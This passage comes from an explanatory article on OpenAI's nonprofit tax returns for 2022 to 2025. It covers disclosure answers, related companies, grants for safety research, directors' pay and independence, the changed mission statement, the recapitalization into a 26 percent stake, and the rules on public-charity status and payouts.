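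For comparison, the pay schedules in the same returns show that some directors and officers received profits interests, which are rights to a share of a partnership's future gains. OpenAI noted that these had a liquidation value of $0 when granted, meaning the holder would have received nothing if the partnership had sold everything and paid out the proceeds that day. The interests could still be valuable because they gave holders a share of later gains. Four people on the 2022 pay table and three on the 2023 table took part in the arrangement, and the pay columns include no value for it.

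OpenAI also disclosed on the 2022 return that nine people had taken part in the arrangement in 2019, nine in 2020 and six in 2021. It had probably left the arrangement off the returns for those years, since it would otherwise have had little reason to report the numbers later.

### Press reports and the governing documents

The 2022 return became news in December 2023, soon after the fight over Altman's job had drawn attention to OpenAI's unusual structure. CNBC correctly reported that the nonprofit had declared revenue of about $45,000, and contrasted this with the size of the business. Revenue had been even lower in 2021, at $11,728, but few people outside the field were looking at OpenAI's tax filings then.

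The $45,000 in such a headline covers only what the charity itself received. OpenAI's operating companies reported their income separately, so the figure is neither OpenAI's total income nor evidence of tax avoidance. The public return had once been a fairly complete account of OpenAI's finances, but by 2022 it covered almost none of them.

OpenAI added its note about the investment interest and the profit caps to the next return, which Altman signed on 13 November 2024. The notes to the 2022 schedule contained only the partnerships' full names, addresses and EINs. The press attention may have prompted the change, though the new holding companies also gave OpenAI a reason to add an explanation.

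OpenAI had long stated on its returns that the public could see its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest policy on request. In January 2024 Paresh Dave of Wired reported that when Wired asked for them in December 2023, OpenAI declined to provide most of them and supplied a financial statement that left out the bulk of its operations. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI followed industry practice, which since 2022 had meant not giving out additional internal documents.

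The returns fit that account poorly.

| Return | OpenAI's answer on public access |
|---|---|
| 2021 | Available upon request |
| 2022 | "Documents available upon request." |
| 2023 | "No documents available to the public except as required by law." |
| 2024 | The same as for 2023 |

If the practice changed in 2022, the answer on that year's return was wrong for at least part of the year. OpenAI had an extension until 15 November 2023 to file the return, so it probably gave that answer only weeks before it turned Wired down. The most likely explanation is that whoever prepared the return copied the previous year's answer. But an officer signed the return under penalty of perjury, and anyone who relied on the answer would have been misled.

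OpenAI corrected the wording on its next return. Federal disclosure rules allowed the new policy, because they require a charity to share only its returns and exemption application. The IRS asks whether a charity also shares its current bylaws, conflict-of-interest policy and accounts, but doesn't require it to. Wired's report is therefore good evidence that OpenAI withdrew a voluntary commitment.

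The operating agreements of OpenAI Holdings and OpenAI Global would settle most questions about the nonprofit's interest, because they set the caps and the order of payment. Those agreements belong to the companies, and the commitment on the nonprofit's returns may never have covered them.

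## The returns for 2024 and 2025: grants, governance and the stake in OpenAI

Sam Altman signed the nonprofit's return for 2024 on 17 November 2025, three weeks after the recapitalization, in which OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares. The nonprofit's new name, OpenAI Foundation, is at the top of the return, but almost everything else describes the old structure because the return covers the year to 31 December 2024.

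### The last return under the old structure

OpenAI's nonprofit reported revenue of $691,271 for 2024, all but $4,433 of it investment income. It spent $7,775,308, 98 percent of it on grants. It paid for the grants mostly from savings, so its net assets fell by a third, to $14,048,303. Its total assets were $14.7 million, nearly all cash, and it again reported no value for its stake in OpenAI's for-profit business.

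For 2023, OpenAI reported that consolidated audited accounts included the nonprofit. For 2024, it answered no to the same question, possibly by mistake. It reported only that an independent accountant had compiled or reviewed the nonprofit's accounts, a lighter check than an audit. On the 2024 return, OpenAI also repeated its contradictory answers about a written policy on joint ventures.

The 2024 return also helps explain the anonymous $5 million the nonprofit received in 2023. The public support test's 2 percent limit for each private donor fell from about $835,545 on the 2023 return to $177,377 on the 2024 return, because the large gifts of 2019 had dropped out of the five-year window. OpenAI again excluded nothing above the limit. If the money came directly from private donors, there must have been at least 29 of them, up from the minimum of seven implied by the 2023 return, so a payment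 through another public charity is a much simpler explanation.

OpenAI listed 13 related companies on Schedule R, including seven that were not on the 2023 return.

| Type | Companies | Direct controlling entity |
|---|---|---|
| Disregarded entity | OpenAI GP LLC | The nonprofit |
| Partnerships | OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC, Aestas LLC | OpenAI GP LLC |
| US corporations | OpenAI LLC | OpenAI GP LLC |
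| | OAI Corporation | OpenAI Holdings LLC |
| | OpenAI International Inc | OpenAI LLC |
| Foreign corporations | Companies in Ireland, Singapore, France, Japan, the UK and Canada | OpenAI LLC |

Five of the six foreign companies have OpenAI or OAI in their names. The sixth, Summerlight Technologies Ltd in Toronto, would be easy to miss in a search. OpenAI left the columns for income, assets and percentage ownership blank for every company.

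It reported that they performed services for the nonprofit, shared facilities or other assets with it, and paid it reimbursements. It gave no dollar amounts, although it had given them for each year from 2020 to 2023. The IRS probably didn't require the amounts, since OpenAI reported that no company met the ownership test in section 512(b)(13). But the earlier amounts had been the best evidence in the returns of how much money passed between the nonprofit and the business.

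### Grants for AI safety research

Grants almost tripled in 2024, to $7,610,333. About 82 percent of the money went to work on AI safety.

| Recipient or purpose | Amount | Share of grants |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research | $4,927,000 | 64.7% |
| AI Safety Fund | $1,000,000 | 13.1% |
| Center for AI Safety | $333,333 | 4.4% |
| Operation Hope | $500,000 | 6.6% |
| Turnio PBC | $500,000 | 6.6% |
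| Four smaller grants | $350,000 | 4.6% |

Superalignment is OpenAI's term for research on how people can control AI systems more capable than themselves. The nonprofit made 14 grants for this research, 13 of them to universities. Carnegie Mellon and the University of California, Berkeley received $950,000 each, Stanford $524,000 and Harvard $518,000. The other grant, of $250,000, went to EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group. The $5 million gift from 2023 would have covered all 14, but OpenAI reported no donor restrictions on its assets, so the gift may be unrelated to the grants.

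Turnio, a company in Denver, was the only recipient that was neither a charity nor a public body. OpenAI listed the purpose of Turnio's grant as "LLMs for Education/Health/Economics". The smaller grants went to Khan Academy, for use of its AI tutor in school districts, and to groups working on public benefits, small-scale farming and criminal justice.

### Directors' pay and independence

The board had nine voting members at the end of 2024, up from three a year earlier. OpenAI counted everyone except Altman as independent, but related organizations paid all nine.

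| Director | Pay from related organizations |
|---|---|
| Lawrence Summers | $143,702 |
| Adam D'Angelo | $140,000 |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | $140,000 |
| Bret Taylor (chair) | $140,000 |
| Nicole Seligman | $127,500 |
| Fidji Simo | $127,500 |
| Paul Nakasone | $99,030 |
| Sam Altman | $65,638 |
| Zico Kolter | $53,494 |

This was a change from 2023, when no outside director was paid, according to ProPublica. Some of the smaller amounts probably went to directors who served only part of the year.

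The IRS's instructions for Form 990 set several conditions for counting a director as independent. The director can't be a paid officer or employee of the charity or a related organization, or receive more than $10,000 from these organizations as an independent contractor, not counting reasonable pay for serving on the board. Neither the director nor a family member can have been involved in certain loans, grants or business deals with the charity or its related organizations. Altman fails the first condition, but the other eight directors can meet all of them if their fees were reasonable pay for board work.

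OpenAI reported that each of the eight directors worked five hours a week for the nonprofit and none for related organizations. For a full year, $140,000 comes to about $540 an hour. The companies that these directors were supposed to oversee paid them. The IRS definition of "independent" allows this, so the term means less on the form than it does in ordinary use.

The directors also choose their own successors. OpenAI explained in Schedule O that the nonprofit's members elect the board, and that these members are the directors. No outside group can vote them out, although state attorneys general can go to court.

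Three people on the pay table held profits interests. The IRS asks filers to list the people and the amounts, but OpenAI gave only the number of people. The most likely three are treasurer and secretary Chris Clark and former directors Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, because all three had long worked for the business. If one was an outside director, that would matter more for the board's independence than the fees do.

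### The mission statement

On its returns for 2022 and 2023, OpenAI described its mission as building general-purpose AI "that safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". On its return for 2024, it wrote that its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". The new version omits "safely" and the phrase about financial return.

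Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor of management at Tufts University, noticed the change and wrote that OpenAI no longer seemed to put the same emphasis on safety. He added that the new wording coincided with OpenAI's transformation into a business increasingly focused on profits. The programmer Simon Willison compared the statements year by year and found that OpenAI added "safely" on its 2022 return, so Fortune (2026) was wrong to report that the word had been in every earlier filing. Before the 2022 return, the statements mentioned safe AI technology in a separate sentence, as something OpenAI wanted to help build.

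The new wording is also older than the criticism suggests. It closely follows the mission in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, so whoever prepared the return may have replaced an outdated description with the standard one. OpenAI still uses the word "safely" elsewhere in the return. Its list of accomplishments refers to "building general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" when describing the Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI formed in May 2024 to oversee safety measures for its models.

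The phrase about financial return no longer appears anywhere in the filing. Its removal is harder to dismiss as routine editing, because OpenAI had removed the limits on what investors could earn by the time Altman signed the filing. Neither change altered the nonprofit's legal purpose, which depends on its certificate of incorporation, not its tax filings.

### How a residual interest became shares

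In the recapitalization, the nonprofit exchanged its old rights, mainly the residual interest in profits above the caps, for about 26 percent of OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company that must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public benefit. The nonprofit now has a claim on the company's value at any level of success, and the price investors pay for shares gives a basis for valuing its stake.

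Whether this was a good trade depends on how much the company is eventually worth. Suppose that C is the most that investors and employees could have received under the caps, and V is the total that the business eventually pays to all its owners. Leaving aside the nonprofit's small investment interest and any later dilution, the two arrangements compare as follows:

- The residual interest pays V − C if V is greater than C, and otherwise nothing.
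- The shares pay 0.26 × V.
- The two are equal when V − C = 0.26 × V, which gives V = C ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 × C.

If the caps added up to $1 trillion, for example, the nonprofit would get more from shares than from the residual interest unless the business paid out more than about $1.35 trillion. With a total payout of $500 billion, the shares would bring in $130 billion and the residual interest nothing. With $10 trillion, the shares would bring in $2.6 trillion and the residual interest $9 trillion. By taking shares, the nonprofit gave up much of its potential gain from an extreme success in return for a large share of the gains from a more ordinary one.

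The Foundation kept some of that potential gain. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Bret Taylor (2025) wrote that it would receive additional ownership if the company reached a valuation milestone. He also wrote that the nonprofit remained in control of the company, so its 26 percent economic stake does not measure its power.

The new structure could also change what the Foundation has to report on Schedule R. The Foundation holds 26 percent of OpenAI Group's value, well short of a majority. But OpenAI Group is a corporation, and the tax code also counts a majority of a corporation's votes as control, even under the narrower test in section 512(b)(13). If the Foundation's shares carry most of the votes, it may again have to report dollar amounts for its dealings with OpenAI Group.

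### The $167 billion stake

The nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million in net assets. At the end of the year it held about $140.2 billion in equity and rights to another $26.8 billion in shares, according to a New York Times report on the 2025 return, quoted by Slashdot. The total of $167 billion made the Foundation the largest US charity by assets, ahead of Harvard University, the hospitals affiliated with Kaiser Permanente, the Lilly Endowment and the Gates Foundation.

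OpenAI's own estimates of the stake had been rising for months. In September 2025, Taylor wrote in *Statement on OpenAI's Nonprofit and PBC* (2025) that the planned stake would exceed $100 billion. By the day of the recapitalization, his figure was about $130 billion. If that was 26 percent of the company, the company was worth about $500 billion. The year-end equity figure implies a value of about $539 billion, assuming the percentage had not changed.

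The increase in the value of the Foundation's equity must have come from a higher share price or a different way of valuing the shares. SoftBank, a Japanese conglomerate, finalized a $41 billion investment about two months after the recapitalization, according to Bizz Buzz, but new investment alone wouldn't explain the increase. Selling new shares at an unchanged price raises a company's total value without changing the value of existing holdings.

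OpenAI must have valued the shares at either their year-end market value or their value on the day the nonprofit received them, not at the original cost of the nonprofit's interest, which was close to zero. The rise of about $10 billion since October makes year-end market value more likely.

The other $26.8 billion is less certain. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the rights behind this figure as warrants, which let the holder acquire shares on set terms. The value of a warrant tied to a future milestone depends on assumptions about how likely the company is to reach it. The 26 percent stake does not include these rights.

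The gain also complicates comparisons with earlier years. If the Foundation treated the recapitalization as an exchange of one asset for another, it could report the gain as revenue, bringing total revenue for 2025 above $100 billion. If it treated the gain as a change in the value of an existing investment, it would add the amount directly to net assets, and revenue would barely change. Net assets would be the same under either treatment, and neither would give the Foundation more cash to spend.

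### Grants and the 5 percent rule

The Foundation awarded about $41 million in grants to more than 200 organizations in 2025, probably nearly all of it through one program. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reported awards to 208 groups, averaging about $195,000, for work such as technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. In 2024, most of the grant money had gone to safety research. The nonprofit didn't have $41 million at the start of 2025, so it must have raised new money or promised some grants before it had the cash.

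The grants came to about 0.025 percent of the stake's year-end value of $167 billion. A private foundation generally has to pay out about 5 percent of its investment assets each year, which would be $8.35 billion on a stake of that size. Because the Foundation held the shares for only the last 65 days of 2025, a private foundation in its position would have had to pay out about $1.5 billion for that period, and would have had until the end of 2026 to do so.

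The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity, not a private foundation, despite its name. In *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, Ellen Aprill explains why it still qualifies as one after the recapitalization. On Schedule A for 2024, OpenAI reported public support of 86.75 percent, far above the required third. A charity can also qualify on the previous year's percentage, so the 2024 figure also qualified it for 2025.

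The stake itself hardly affects the public support test, because the test measures income rather than wealth and excludes gains on capital assets. Dividends do count toward total support. From 2020 to 2024, the nonprofit had $8.9 million in total support, including $7.7 million in public support. Another $14.2 million in dividends, about 0.01 percent of the value of its equity, would have raised the total to $23.1 million and cut the public share to the one-third threshold. A large gift from OpenAI Group would also lower the share, because only a small part of it would count as public support. A charity that falls below a third can still qualify with as little as 10 percent if it has other evidence of public support.

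If the Foundation lost its public-charity status, it might have to give up control of OpenAI, because a private foundation and its insiders generally can't keep more than 20 percent of a company's voting stock. A 5 percent payout would also be hard to fund without selling shares every year. OpenAI therefore has reasons to protect the status, however much it plans to give away.

Grants have grown quickly since then. In March 2026 the Foundation planned to spend $1 billion that year, mainly on the life sciences and protecting society from AI risks such as biological threats, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). It put Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, in charge of its work on AI resilience, the Associated Press (2026) reported, and hired Jacob Trefethen from the funder Coefficient Giving to lead its health and life sciences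 grants. By early December it had approved $1 billion in commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网. The commitments are about 24 times the 2025 total but only 0.6 percent of the stake's value at the end of 2025.

Critics have worried less about the pace of the Foundation's giving than about its other job, controlling the company. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the Foundation's governance structure alarmed nonprofit leaders and watchdogs most. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) credited the Foundation with progress on its philanthropy, "if perhaps slowly", but saw early signs that it was not overseeing OpenAI Group as closely as the restructuring agreements intended. The group warned that the Foundation might not have the staff or the access to provide that oversight.
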